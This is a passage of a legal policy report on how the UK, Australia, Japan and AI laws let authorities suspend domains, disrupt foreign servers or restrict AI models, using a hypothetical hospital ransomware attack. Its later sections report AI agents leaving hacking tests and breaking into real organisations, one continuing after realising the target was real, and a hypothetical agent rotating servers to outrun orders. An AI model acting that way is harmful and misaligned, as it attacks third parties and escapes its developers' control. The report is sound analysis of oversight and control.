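British police previously had no power to make a company suspend an IP address or domain name, so they had to ask. Such requests usually work within the country. Nominet, which runs the registry for names ending in .uk, suspends names voluntarily under its Criminal Practices Policy, and most British registrars and hosting firms also cooperate. Nominet's *UK Crime and Policing Act* reports government assurances that voluntary suspension will still be tried first. Nominet has opened its policy to the Gambling Commission and plans to add the tax authority, HMRC, because both will be able to apply for court orders.

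British companies occasionally do not respond to law enforcement requests to suspend servers. In October 2024, Europol led an operation against Redline Stealer, malware that copies saved passwords and card details from browsers. The National Crime Agency (NCA) learned of several Redline servers in the UK and persuaded hosting firms to suspend most of them. One firm registered in the UK never responded, which the Home Office says made the operation less effective.

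The bigger problem is abroad, where many companies act only on a court order. The UK has 26 registrars accredited by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, while other countries have more than 1,000. British police cannot build a working relationship with all of them. The NCA estimated that it lacked the legal power to act abroad in 10 to 40 cases a year, each involving several IP addresses or domain names.

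The Home Office considered creating an order for use only abroad, which would have kept the voluntary system in Britain unchanged. It rejected this because British police would still have had no way to deal with a firm like the one in the Redline case, and could not have joined other countries in suspending domain names at the same time. Applying the orders to British companies would also cost those companies little. The Home Office estimated that domestic orders would make up for that cost if they prevented three frauds or thirteen cybercrimes in ten years.

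Some respondents to a 2023 consultation feared that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily once a court procedure existed. The Home Office replied that a judge can make an order only if a voluntary request would fail or would seriously harm efforts against the crime. This condition keeps officers from going to court unnecessarily, but a company can still insist on an order, and its insistence helps to show that a voluntary request would fail.

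### What the judge must believe

The judge needs reasonable grounds to believe that four conditions are met:

1. Someone is using the address or name for serious crime.
2. The case has one of the listed links to the United Kingdom.
3. Preventing access is necessary and proportionate to stop that use.
4. Nobody will prevent access without an order, or doing it another way would seriously prejudice the effort against the crime.

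The two kinds of order differ in a few ways:

| | IP address | Domain name |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | A company that allocates IP addresses it received for that purpose | A registry or registrar |
| When the crime takes place | Now | Now or in the future |
| Link to the UK | A UK person is the user or a victim, the device is in the UK, or the crime is connected with unlicensed gambling | The same, but including future users and victims, and with the name hosted on a device in the UK |
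| Maximum length | 12 months, renewable | 12 months, renewable |

The difference in timing matters if investigators find a list of spare domain names in a piece of malware. They can ask a judge to suspend those names before the attackers use them, whereas with a list of spare IP addresses they have to wait until the attackers start using each one.

A "UK person" can be a British citizen, anyone who lives in the UK, or a British company or association. A crime counts as serious if an adult with no previous convictions could reasonably expect at least three years in prison. This is stricter than the test in the American agreements and the EU's production orders, which require only a maximum sentence of at least three years. But a crime also counts if it involves violence, brings substantial financial gain, or is committed by many people pursuing a common purpose. A ransomware attack on a hospital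 should easily qualify.

The part about a common purpose is so broad that, read literally, it could cover a website that protesters use to organise a mass sit-in, even if each of them commits only a minor offence. The government's *Crime and Policing Bill: serious crime factsheet* (2025) cites the tests of necessity and proportionality in response to concerns about free expression. Those tests should protect most protest sites, but judges have a lot of discretion in applying them.

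An attack by an AI agent could also fall outside the law if nobody intended it, because the Schedule defines crime as conduct that amounts to a criminal offence, or would if it all happened in the UK. The Budapest Convention raises the same difficulty. Officers could probably still get a first order, but they could struggle to renew it if they later learned that nobody had committed a crime, even if the agent was still dangerous.

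### Getting an order, and challenging one

Police, the NCA, HMRC and the Financial Conduct Authority can apply for these orders, as can the Gambling Commission's enforcement officers in England and Wales. A senior officer, such as a police superintendent, must make or authorise the application. In Scotland, the public prosecutor applies to a sheriff.

In England and Wales, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* set out the procedure. The company and anyone else affected normally get at least two business days to respond. The judge can skip this period if the delay would defeat the purpose of the application, and can also accept an oral application or decide without a hearing. The applicant must declare that the application discloses everything material to the decision. A judge could therefore make an urgent order within hours, but neither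 the Schedule nor the rules set a deadline for the decision. The Schedule also sets no fixed time for the company to comply, whereas the EU has a one-hour limit for terrorist content.

A company that receives notice of an application must keep it secret unless a judge or a suitable officer permits disclosure. The order itself can require further secrecy until a stated date. Nominet points out that this would prevent a registry and the registrar that sold the domain name from warning each other. Secrecy may keep the attackers from preparing for a suspension, but they will notice it when their server stops responding.

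A judge can change or cancel an order at the request of "any person affected by the order", including a customer whose website has gone offline. The Schedule has no separate appeal procedure. Officers can ask for any number of extensions, each of up to 12 months. A judge can grant an extension only if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the suspension is still necessary and proportionate.

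A judge must approve every suspension order, whereas the EU's removal orders don't need a judge's approval. Even so, the company may not get a chance to object beforehand.

### What makes a foreign company obey

The Schedule covers companies abroad and makes it easy to deliver an order to them. Officers can send it electronically or leave it at the company's British office. As a last resort, they can make it available for inspection somewhere in the UK and take steps to tell the company about it.

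Delivering an order abroad does not let Britain enforce it there. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the order has the effect of a court order, and disobeying it can be contempt of court. As with British orders for data, the threat of contempt proceedings matters mainly to companies with staff or assets in Britain. The Home Office acknowledged in its impact assessment that a British order "cannot compel foreign entities to act upon it" and that some jurisdictions would never cooperate.

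The government is mainly relying on companies that are willing to help but want a judge's decision first. This is a reasonable way to deal with a large registrar whose policy is to act on court orders. The registrar's lawyers can rely on the order, and its own terms will usually allow it to suspend the customer. But the Schedule does not protect the registrar if the customer sues abroad.

The government also points to ICANN, which gives its members guidance on recognising foreign court orders. ICANN's standard contract for registries requires them to take reasonable steps to investigate and respond to law enforcement reports of illegal conduct. A registry could investigate and respond but still decline to suspend a name. IP addresses are harder to suspend. M3AAWG (2023), an international industry group that fights online abuse, explains that the regional bodies responsible for IP addresses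 record who holds them but have no practical control over how the holders use them.

The government's factsheet says that British authorities would consider police cooperation and mutual legal assistance if a foreign company refused. A request for mutual legal assistance would again have to wait for central authorities to process it, and the company's government would need a power under its own law to suspend the address or name. If the request took ten months, the European Commission's average, a 12-month suspension that started on the day of the British order would have two months left when the foreign authorities acted. British officers could ask for an extension, but the attackers would already have had ten months to move.

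The same Act lets ministers make regulations to carry out legally binding agreements on sharing law enforcement information, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026: international co-operation factsheet*. But Schedule 18 does not rest on any agreement by another country to carry out British suspension orders.

M3AAWG suggested that Britain could also put pressure on registries that refuse to deal with abuse by creating a list of sanctioned companies, modelled on its existing financial sanctions. This might work on a registry that wanted British customers or banking services, but it would take much longer than an attack.

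### When the power began, and how often police may use it

The Schedule did not take effect at Royal Assent but required secondary legislation, which the Home Office told Nominet it expected by the end of November. Tupikova (2026) reported in *Gambling Commission Domain and IP Suspension Powers Take Effect* that the orders became available to Gambling Commission officers on 30 November. It is less clear whether the police and the NCA could apply from the same day. By 5 December, even the Gambling Commission had held the power for less than a week, too short a time to show how foreign companies will respond.

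The Home Office expects officers to seek about 450 orders a year. It based this on a National Police Chiefs' Council report that companies had rejected 458 voluntary requests in the previous year. The Home Office therefore assumes that nearly every refusal will lead to an application. The actual number may be lower if officers decide that some cases are not worth a superintendent's time, or higher if they apply in cases where they would not have asked a foreign company informally.

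One order can cover several addresses or names, so there should be more than 450 suspensions if companies comply. Even so, the British authorities have been sending American companies about 10,000 requests for data a year under the CLOUD Act agreement, more than twenty times the number of suspension orders the Home Office expects worldwide.

The Home Office plans to measure success by counting the orders that companies carry out and the IP addresses and domain names that police are still unable to suspend. It does not think it can show how much crime the suspensions prevent, because too many other things affect crime. Separate figures for British and foreign companies would be especially useful, because a high overall success rate could come mostly from British companies, which the government expects will need very few orders.

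### The risk to other users

Many customers may share an IP address. Hosting firms put hundreds of small websites on one machine, and some security services place their own servers in front of their customers' servers and have customers share addresses. Suspending an address because of one criminal can therefore cut off innocent people. The apparent criminal may also be a victim whose website or server someone else has taken over.

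M3AAWG raised this objection during the 2023 consultation, citing Microsoft's 2014 seizure of 23 domains belonging to No-IP. No-IP lets people give a fixed name to a home computer whose IP address keeps changing, and nearly five million names depended on those domains. Microsoft was trying to stop malware, but it also interrupted service for 1.8 million innocent customers.

The government answers that several people have to approve an order before it takes effect. A senior officer authorises the application, and the judge considers whether the suspension is proportionate. The company can then ask for the order to be changed. These safeguards are useful only if someone in the process knows who else uses the address, and the Schedule does not expressly require officers to find out. Officers must disclose material facts, which should include any sharing of the address they know about, but they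 may know very little about an address at a foreign hosting firm.

Bystanders may have trouble using their right to challenge the order. Officers must notify anyone affected unless the judge allows otherwise, but they cannot notify people they have not identified. A hosting firm bound to secrecy may be unable to tell customers why their websites have stopped working. A small shop could lose a week's sales before its owner learns of the order.

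The Schedule may allow more precise action against domain names than Microsoft took in 2014. Its definition of a registry includes a company that keeps a register of names one level further down, such as the customers' names under a single No-IP domain. A judge could arguably order such a company to suspend one customer's name and leave the others working. There is no equivalent for an IP address that several customers share, so officers would do better to ask the hosting firm to remove the harmful customer, which it can do without blocking the address.

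M3AAWG also warned that criminals can move faster than the people trying to stop them. Some malware generates thousands of possible domain names a day, and the attackers need to register only one. Other attackers rotate their content through many infected home computers, so suspending one address might cut off a family's internet connection and barely affect the attack. The power to suspend names in advance helps against malware that generates domain names if investigators have worked out how it chooses them, but M3AAWG cautions that some of those names may already belong to legitimate users.

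### The hospital, with servers in Britain and abroad

Suppose the hospital is in Manchester and the attack begins at 1 a.m. on a Saturday. The server belongs to a hosting firm in Leeds, and the infected machines find it through a .uk domain name. The police would first ask the firm to suspend the IP address and Nominet to suspend the domain name. If both agreed, the attackers could lose contact with the infected machines by morning without a court order.

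If the Leeds firm did not answer, a superintendent could authorise an urgent application. The hospital and its patients would provide the link to the UK, and the firm's silence would help to show that an order was necessary. The normal notice period would delay a decision until at least the following week and allow more damage, so the police would ask a judge to act without notice. If a judge was available and agreed, the firm could receive the order that day and would risk punishment for contempt by ignoring it.

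The order would require the firm to prevent access to the server's IP address, but not to switch off the machine, delete the program or hand over the disc. The program could keep running and might still communicate through a second address. Files it had already encrypted at the hospital would stay encrypted. If the police wanted the attackers' keys, they would need a separate way to get the data, and they might want to copy the server before its owner noticed the suspension.

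The police could also use the power if the hospital were in Munich, because the device is in the UK and that link does not require a British victim. German investigators cannot apply for an order, so they would have to persuade a British officer to apply. Suspending the .uk name would be harder if the server were in Ohio. A British registry is not one of the listed links, so without a British user or victim, a judge might be unable to order the suspension. Nominet could still suspend the name voluntarily.

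Now suppose that the hospital is in Manchester and the server is abroad. A British judge could make the same order, because the victims are in the UK, but its force would depend on the hosting firm:

| Hosting firm | If it wants a court order first | If it ignores the order |
|---|---|---|
| In Ohio, with an office in London | Can suspend the address the same day | Britain can pursue contempt against the firm and its British assets |
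| In Ohio, with no British business | Can suspend the address the same day | Police cooperation, then mutual legal assistance |
| In a country that does not cooperate with Britain | Can suspend the address, if local law allows | Britain has no practical way to compel it |

The new law could make a real difference with the first two firms, because British investigators could send them a judge's order as well as a request for data. The firm that rents servers mainly to criminals is the least likely to obey such an order, and attackers have the most reason to choose it.

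British police might try to bypass such a firm by seeking orders against British internet providers. The Schedule defines an IP address provider as a company that allocates addresses, as many British internet providers do. It does not expressly require the company to have allocated the address in question, so a judge might be able to order a British provider to block its customers' access to the server abroad. The government's explanations suggest a narrower reading, because they describe orders to the companies responsible for the address or name. If courts accepted the wider reading, police could protect many British hospitals without the foreign firm's help, but attacks from the server on hospitals in other countries would continue.

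Under either reading, an AI agent that rented a new server every six hours could stay ahead of these orders, as it could of the EU's production orders. The police would have to go back to a judge for each new address and show that it was already being used for crime. Suspending the agent's domain name might hinder it for longer.

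## Warrants and laws that let a state disrupt foreign computers itself

Australia and Japan let their officers enter a computer remotely and disable what is running on it, so they can act even if the hosting firm ignores foreign court orders. But if the computer is abroad, the officers are using their state's power in another state's territory, which the limits on jurisdiction to enforce normally forbid. Australian law usually requires the other country's consent, but Japanese law does not.

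### Australia's data disruption warrants

The Australian Parliament created data disruption warrants in 2021, in the Surveillance Legislation Amendment (Identify and Disrupt) Act. A warrant lets the Australian Federal Police add, copy, delete or alter data on a computer to frustrate a crime, generally one with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Julian Leeser, an opposition politician, told Parliament in 2026 that the powers were designed to stop criminals as well as watch them.

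The Department of Home Affairs' *Surveillance Devices Act 2004 Annual Report 2024–25* says the warrants are for cases where prosecution is not feasible. An AFP deputy commissioner told an inquiry that they were especially valuable when police had little chance of identifying or arresting the offenders, according to AAP's *Secret surveillance powers probe targets privacy fears*. Investigators in the hospital case would be in that position if the server's renter had given a false name.

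A specially trained officer, at least a superintendent, must endorse the application. It then goes to a federal judge or to a member of the Administrative Review Tribunal, a body that reviews government decisions. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Surveillance Devices Act 2004* (2026) contains the test. The judge or member must be satisfied that the police have reasonable grounds for their suspicion and that the disruption is "reasonably necessary and proportionate", given the offences. They must also consider:

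- how likely the disruption is to frustrate the crime, and whether there is another way to do it;
- how far it would affect people who are using a computer lawfully, and what the police propose to do about that;
- whether anyone would temporarily lose money or other property.

The British law on suspension orders does not expressly require anyone to ask about other users, so Australia's test is better in this respect.

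A warrant lasts up to 90 days, and the police can ask for extensions. It can cover a particular computer or any computer that a person uses or is likely to use, even if the police do not know who that person is. Officers may conceal what they have done. They may cause material loss to lawful users only if it is reasonably necessary and proportionate, and they must report any such loss to the Commonwealth Ombudsman within seven days of learning of it.

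In an emergency, a senior officer can authorise the disruption first and seek approval from a judge or tribunal member within 48 hours. The officer can do this only if applying for a warrant first is impractical and the danger is imminent, whether of serious violence against someone or of major damage to property. A cyberattack on a hospital that endangers patients may not count as violence, so the police might have to rely on the damage to the hospital's equipment. They could also apply for an ordinary warrant by telephone.

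### When the computer is abroad, or nobody knows where it is

If the data are in another country, Australian police need the consent of an appropriate official there, unless the officer carrying out the warrant is in Australia and the police do not know, and cannot reasonably determine, where the data are. This exception is practical, since the police would not know which government to ask. It also gives them more freedom to act against a server when attackers hide its location.

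The United States made a similar allowance for hidden computers in December 2016, when Rule 41(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure took effect. American magistrate judges can normally issue search warrants only for their own districts. The rule lets them authorise a remote search elsewhere if someone has used technology to conceal a computer's location, or if hackers have damaged computers in at least five districts. It mentions only searching computers and seizing or copying data, but in 2021 the FBI used it to delete malicious code from hundreds of hacked e-mail servers in the United States. When the Justice Department proposed the change in 2013, it said the rule did not purport to authorise searches in foreign countries. It argued that if a hidden computer turned out to be abroad, the warrant would have no legal effect there but would help to show that the search had been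 reasonable.

The Budapest Convention does not fill this gap. Under Article 32, police in one member country may access data stored in another without asking its government only if the data are public or someone with lawful authority to disclose them voluntarily consents. Police could therefore read the attackers' public web page, but the attackers are unlikely to give them access to the server. Article 32 also covers only access to data, so it would not authorise police to delete a program even with consent. The countries drafting the convention could not agree to go further, and the official explanatory report says that other kinds of direct access are neither authorised nor precluded.

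### Seven warrants in four years

Australian police have rarely used data disruption warrants. They obtained two in 2021–22, none the next year and one in 2023–24, according to the Parliament of Australia. In 2024–25 they obtained four, one of them after a tribunal member asked for more information. That same year, Australian agencies obtained 743 warrants for surveillance devices, such as listening and tracking devices.

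The four most recent warrants concerned crimes that included dealing in people's financial information and hacking for fraud or espionage. Nobody used the emergency power in 2023–24 or 2024–25. The Department of Home Affairs does not report how many warrants involved computers abroad, so readers cannot tell how often foreign governments consented or the police relied on the exception for unknown locations.

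The Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, an official who reviews Australia's security laws, found the powers effective in an assessment published in September 2025. The Monitor thought other kinds of warrant would probably not have worked in the cases where police used these powers. Part of the evidence was classified, however, and the Monitor recommended that the government publish more about what the warrants achieve. There have been only seven warrants, so even full disclosure would provide little evidence of how well they work against a fast-moving attack.

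The Monitor was much more critical of how the police obtain warrants. Tribunal members had issued every warrant the Monitor examined, a practice that the Monitor's office, INSLM, calls "inappropriate and unsustainable". The Law Council of Australia (2025), which represents lawyers, highlighted the finding that the system was not fit for purpose given how invasive the powers are. The Monitor recommended that retired judges issue the warrants, with independent technical advice and a public interest monitor to comment on applications. Police would have a legal duty to disclose everything they knew, including facts that weakened their case.

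The Australian Government (2025) agreed to four of the 21 recommendations and to parts of two more. It only "noted" the other 15, including those on who issues warrants, and said it would consider them in a wider reform of surveillance law. It argued that the police were already candid and that a separate system for so few warrants would be impractical. One of the 15 would allow the warrants only when other measures would not be effective, which the government said was already police practice.

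Australia's power to use data disruption warrants was due to expire on 4 September 2026. In March the government introduced a bill to extend the power by three years and remove it from the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission, which had never sought such a warrant in the period the Monitor examined. The bill passed on 20 August and received Royal Assent on 26 August, according to OPAX's *Crimes and Other Legislation Amendment (Omnibus No. 1) Bill 2026* (2026). The Federal Register of Legislation shows that the warrants remained in the Act the next day, without the section on applications by the Commission. Australia has put off addressing the Monitor's main criticism.

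### Japan's active cyber defence law

Japan's parliament passed active cyber defence legislation on 16 May 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan’s Active Cyber Defense Law*. The law lets police enter and neutralise a server before an attack does any damage, even when the threat falls well short of an armed attack on Japan. Japan's military, the Self-Defense Forces, handles the most sophisticated cases, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

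Japan's amended law on police duties lets officers act only if they believe that serious harm to people or property could follow without urgent action. They can act against relay servers as well as the attackers' own machines, according to *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense*. A relay server passes on the attackers' traffic to hide its origin, and it may belong to a business that is unaware of the misuse.

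In Japan, an independent commission must approve the action first. If there is no time, the officers can act and notify the commission afterwards. If the server is abroad, they must also consult the foreign minister beforehand, but the law does not require them to ask the other country. The minister can therefore warn of a diplomatic problem, but that country's government may learn of the operation only later.

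Japan argued for its cybersecurity law by pointing to comparable legal frameworks in Australia, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture*. Australia is an imperfect precedent because its police normally need consent to disrupt data held abroad.

Japan's power to neutralise servers took effect on 1 October 2026. TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) quoted a senior government figure who compared it to the ability to strike enemy bases. Later that month, the government announced that it would respond to a rise in cyberattacks by disabling the computers they came from (Ziegler, *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an*, 2026). By early December, the power had been in force for only two months, too short a time to judge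 its results.

Operators of designated critical infrastructure in Japan have also had to report certain cyber incidents since 1 October. But the government's new powers to collect and act on communications data begin only on 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Until then, the authorities will have to find hostile servers by other means, such as reports from victims and foreign governments.

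Japan Press Weekly's *Gov’t strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025) objects that other countries could treat action against a server on their territory as a pre-emptive act of war. That seems unlikely if Japanese police delete one piece of malware from a rented machine. The objection is stronger if the military shuts down a server that belongs to another government, especially if Japan has misidentified the source of an attack.

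### Whether altering a computer abroad violates sovereignty

States agree that they may not coerce one another over matters each is entitled to decide for itself, such as who governs the country. They disagree about whether a cyber operation that coerces nobody can still violate sovereignty. Their published positions would lead to different answers if foreign officers deleted a harmful program from a server and left everything else alone:

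| Who took the position | Position | Deleting only the program |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2018 and 2022 | International law has no separate rule on sovereignty for cyber operations beyond the ban on coercive intervention | Probably no violation |
| US Department of Defense, 2020 | Not every cyber operation without consent breaks international law | Possibly no violation |
| Germany, 2021, and Canada, 2022 | Sovereignty is a binding rule, but negligible effects do not violate it | Depends on the effects |
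| France, 2019 | Unauthorised entry into French systems, or effects on French territory, may violate sovereignty | Possible violation |
| African Union, 2024 | Any unauthorised entry into computers on a state's territory is unlawful | Violation |

Governments developed these positions largely with military and intelligence operations in mind. Police who act under a warrant may have a weaker case, because they are openly enforcing their own country's law on another country's territory. The rule against this in the *Lotus* judgment applies regardless of how much damage the officers do. A government could therefore take the British position on cyber operations and still object to foreign police altering a server in its territory.

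Supporters of remote disruption can argue that the intrusion is tiny compared with the harm it prevents. Removing malware from a hijacked server may help its owner. Sending officers into a foreign data centre is more intrusive than sending commands over the internet, so a rule made for physical borders may be too strict here. Lubin's argument for distinguishing between kinds of police conduct online lends some support to this view.

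The best argument against letting a state disrupt foreign computers itself is that other countries could do the same. If Australian police may delete a program from a server in Ohio because it is criminal under Australian law, another government could claim the right to delete a dissident's website from a server in Sydney. Requiring consent from the country where the server is located prevents this, even if countries disagree about what is criminal. It also lets local police warn that they are already watching the server or that a local hospital uses it.

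Japan said in 2021 that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty even if it is not unlawful intervention, so it cannot easily justify such operations by denying that sovereignty is a rule. Its government has instead pointed to necessity, which can excuse an act that would otherwise break international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for necessity in 2001. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state.

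Necessity suits criminal attacks better than the other main defence, countermeasures. A state can use countermeasures only against another state that has broken international law, and investigators may have no evidence that any government was involved. But the condition that the act be "the only way" is hard to meet. If the hosting firm would have disconnected its customer after an e-mail, breaking into the server was not Japan's only way to stop the attack.

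### The hospital in Melbourne, and the hospital in Osaka

Suppose the attackers hit a hospital in Melbourne, and investigators trace their program to the small hosting firm in Ohio. The AFP could apply by telephone for a warrant to delete or alter the program. The dangers to the community and to critical infrastructure would both count in favour of issuing it. But because the police know where the server is, they would need an American official's agreement before they accessed it. The Americans might prefer to disable the program themselves, under an American warrant.

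If the attackers had concealed the server's location, the AFP could act from Australia that night without asking another government. If officers then discovered that the server was in Ohio, the exception would no longer apply and they would have to seek consent before continuing.

The warrant could be especially useful if the program kept moving. An EU production order covers only the data one provider holds, and a British suspension order covers only the addresses or names it specifies. An Australian warrant could cover every computer that the unknown attacker was likely to use over the next 90 days, so the police would not have to return to a judge every six hours. They would still need consent for each server whose location they knew. If the program were an AI agent renting its own servers, they would also have to connect those servers to a person, because the warrant can cover computers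 by their link to a person but not by their link to a piece of software. A link to someone who had launched the agent and still used it might be enough. Without such a link, the police would have to identify each computer or its premises.

Suppose a server in Lyon is being used to attack a hospital in Osaka. Japanese police could seek the commission's approval, consult the foreign minister and neutralise the server without French consent. If there was no time to get approval, they could notify the commission afterwards. France might call the operation a violation of its sovereignty, and Japan would have to show that nothing less would have protected the patients. That would be hard if nobody had contacted the hosting firm or French police, but easier if both had failed to act and the attack was still spreading.

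In either case, officers would have reason to copy the server first, because deleting the program might also destroy the keys to the hospital's files. If the program had already spread to a second server, it could keep running there, and the attackers would know the first had been found.

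## AI laws: duties to report and powers to withdraw a model

If the program attacking the hospital is an AI agent, it depends on a model, the trained system that chooses its next step. The company that built the model may unknowingly be running it for the attackers. A government could go to that company instead of tracking down servers, and the first laws on advanced AI give governments some power to do so. The American laws mostly let officials find out what went wrong.

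### What developers must report in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

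The law covers four kinds of incident:

- someone tampers with a model or steals it, and a person is hurt or killed;
- a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

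The last kind does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

California officials can pass a report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The list does not include foreign governments, and the public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. Investigators in Munich therefore could not count on seeing a report about the agent attacking their hospital.

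New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. A report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A new office in the state's financial regulator will register developers, charge them fees and write detailed rules.

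Neither law lets the state switch off a model. A developer that reports an incident on time and leaves the model running has met its reporting duty. California has some indirect influence, because large developers must publish a safety framework and can face a penalty for breaking it. Each company decides what its framework promises, but if it promised to shut down a model in certain circumstances and didn't, the Attorney General could seek a penalty.

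### How the European Commission can restrict a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and power agents. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

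Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems rather than models, but the definitions can be applied to models fairly easily. Withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new users, while recall takes it back from existing users or disables it for them. Recall is therefore the closest thing in the Act to a disabling order.

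A case could go like this:

1. The AI Office requests documents and information from the provider.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including to its source code.
3. The Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.
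4. The Commission requests a measure, such as withdrawal. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to comment first, unless the matter is too urgent.
5. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before the fine.

Most of these steps are optional. The Act requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but does not expressly require one before it asks for a withdrawal. The Commission must still show that a withdrawal is necessary and appropriate, which would be hard without evidence. It could move quickly in an emergency, but the Act sets no fixed deadline for the provider to comply. A European production order can require data within eight hours in such cases.

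| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Power to have a model taken off the market | None | None | Article 93 |

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office's strongest power is to fine. This is right in practice, because Commission officials cannot turn off a model themselves, and a provider willing to risk a fine could leave it on. Scannell also said that the Office cannot restrict models from the European market, but that claim is hard to reconcile with Article 93.

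### Which companies the Commission can reach

The Commission can reach American companies more easily than a British judge can with a suspension order. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there, and most large developers want European customers. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing to answer a request for information even if its model complies with the Act, as Elisabetta Righini, a partner at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web. But using these powers may have political consequences. President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google in July 2026 under a different law.

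Suppose the agent attacking the Munich hospital gets its instructions from a model that an American company runs as an online service. The company can close the attackers' account within minutes, without an order. Article 93 would be a poor substitute because it deals with a model's availability on the market, not with individual customer accounts. Restricting the model in the EU could cut off every European customer while attackers with an American account kept using it.

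The attackers might instead download a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. If they ran that copy on the server in Prague, the developer could not disable it. After a recall, the developer might stop offering the download, but the copy in Prague would keep working.

The Commission could not use Article 93 against the hosting firm, because renting out a machine does not make the firm the model's provider. The attackers do not become providers merely by running a copy either. Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the new version, but Commission guidelines generally reserve this for changes that use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few criminals would use nearly that much, and a fine would do little to deter people whom nobody can identify.

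### Who stopped the agents that left their tests

In July 2026, AI agents left an internal test of their hacking ability at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first break-in to 11 July. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the test runs in response to an alert. It linked the attack on Hugging Face to the agents the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

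By then, Hugging Face's security staff and their own AI agents had stopped the activity on the platform, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model that had driven most of the attack, and restricted access to it. OpenAI's published accounts do not mention a court order or a government demand to stop.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It began the review on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It found three incidents in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) does not mention a legal order either.

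By that time the incidents were over. In one, the model concluded that its target was real and stopped. In another, a public software registry automatically removed a harmful package that a model had uploaded, but 15 systems had already run it. In the third, the model attacked the same organisation in four separate runs and did not stop in any of them on realising that the target was real. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the other when it published its account.

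A faster legal order would have made little difference to organisations that did not know about the attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic could also stop their tests without anyone else's permission, because they controlled the models. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to cases where an agent runs on a server rented from an uncooperative firm and the person running the agent may want it to continue.

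The incidents also exposed a gap in California's reporting rules. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing in August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Most of the law's categories of reportable incidents require physical injury or a catastrophe, so a developer may not have to tell the state when it loses control of agents that break into another company.

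### The Commission's response

The Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began. It sent its first formal requests under the AI Act on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex reported that more than 30 AI companies around the world received one.

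OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents about the incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 9 October, the Commission also held a special meeting of its scientific advisers to discuss losing control of models.

The Commission then asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In an open letter, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

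On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In four months of enforcement, the Commission had publicly used its power to obtain information but had not announced any request to restrict a model.

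Starting with questions makes sense because the Commission needs to know what happened before it can decide whether a restriction is proportionate, and because the companies had already stopped the tests. It is too early to say whether the Commission is reluctant to use Article 93.

### Whether the law covers a model in testing

The companies may also argue that the AI Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that the incidents are exempt because they happened during tests.

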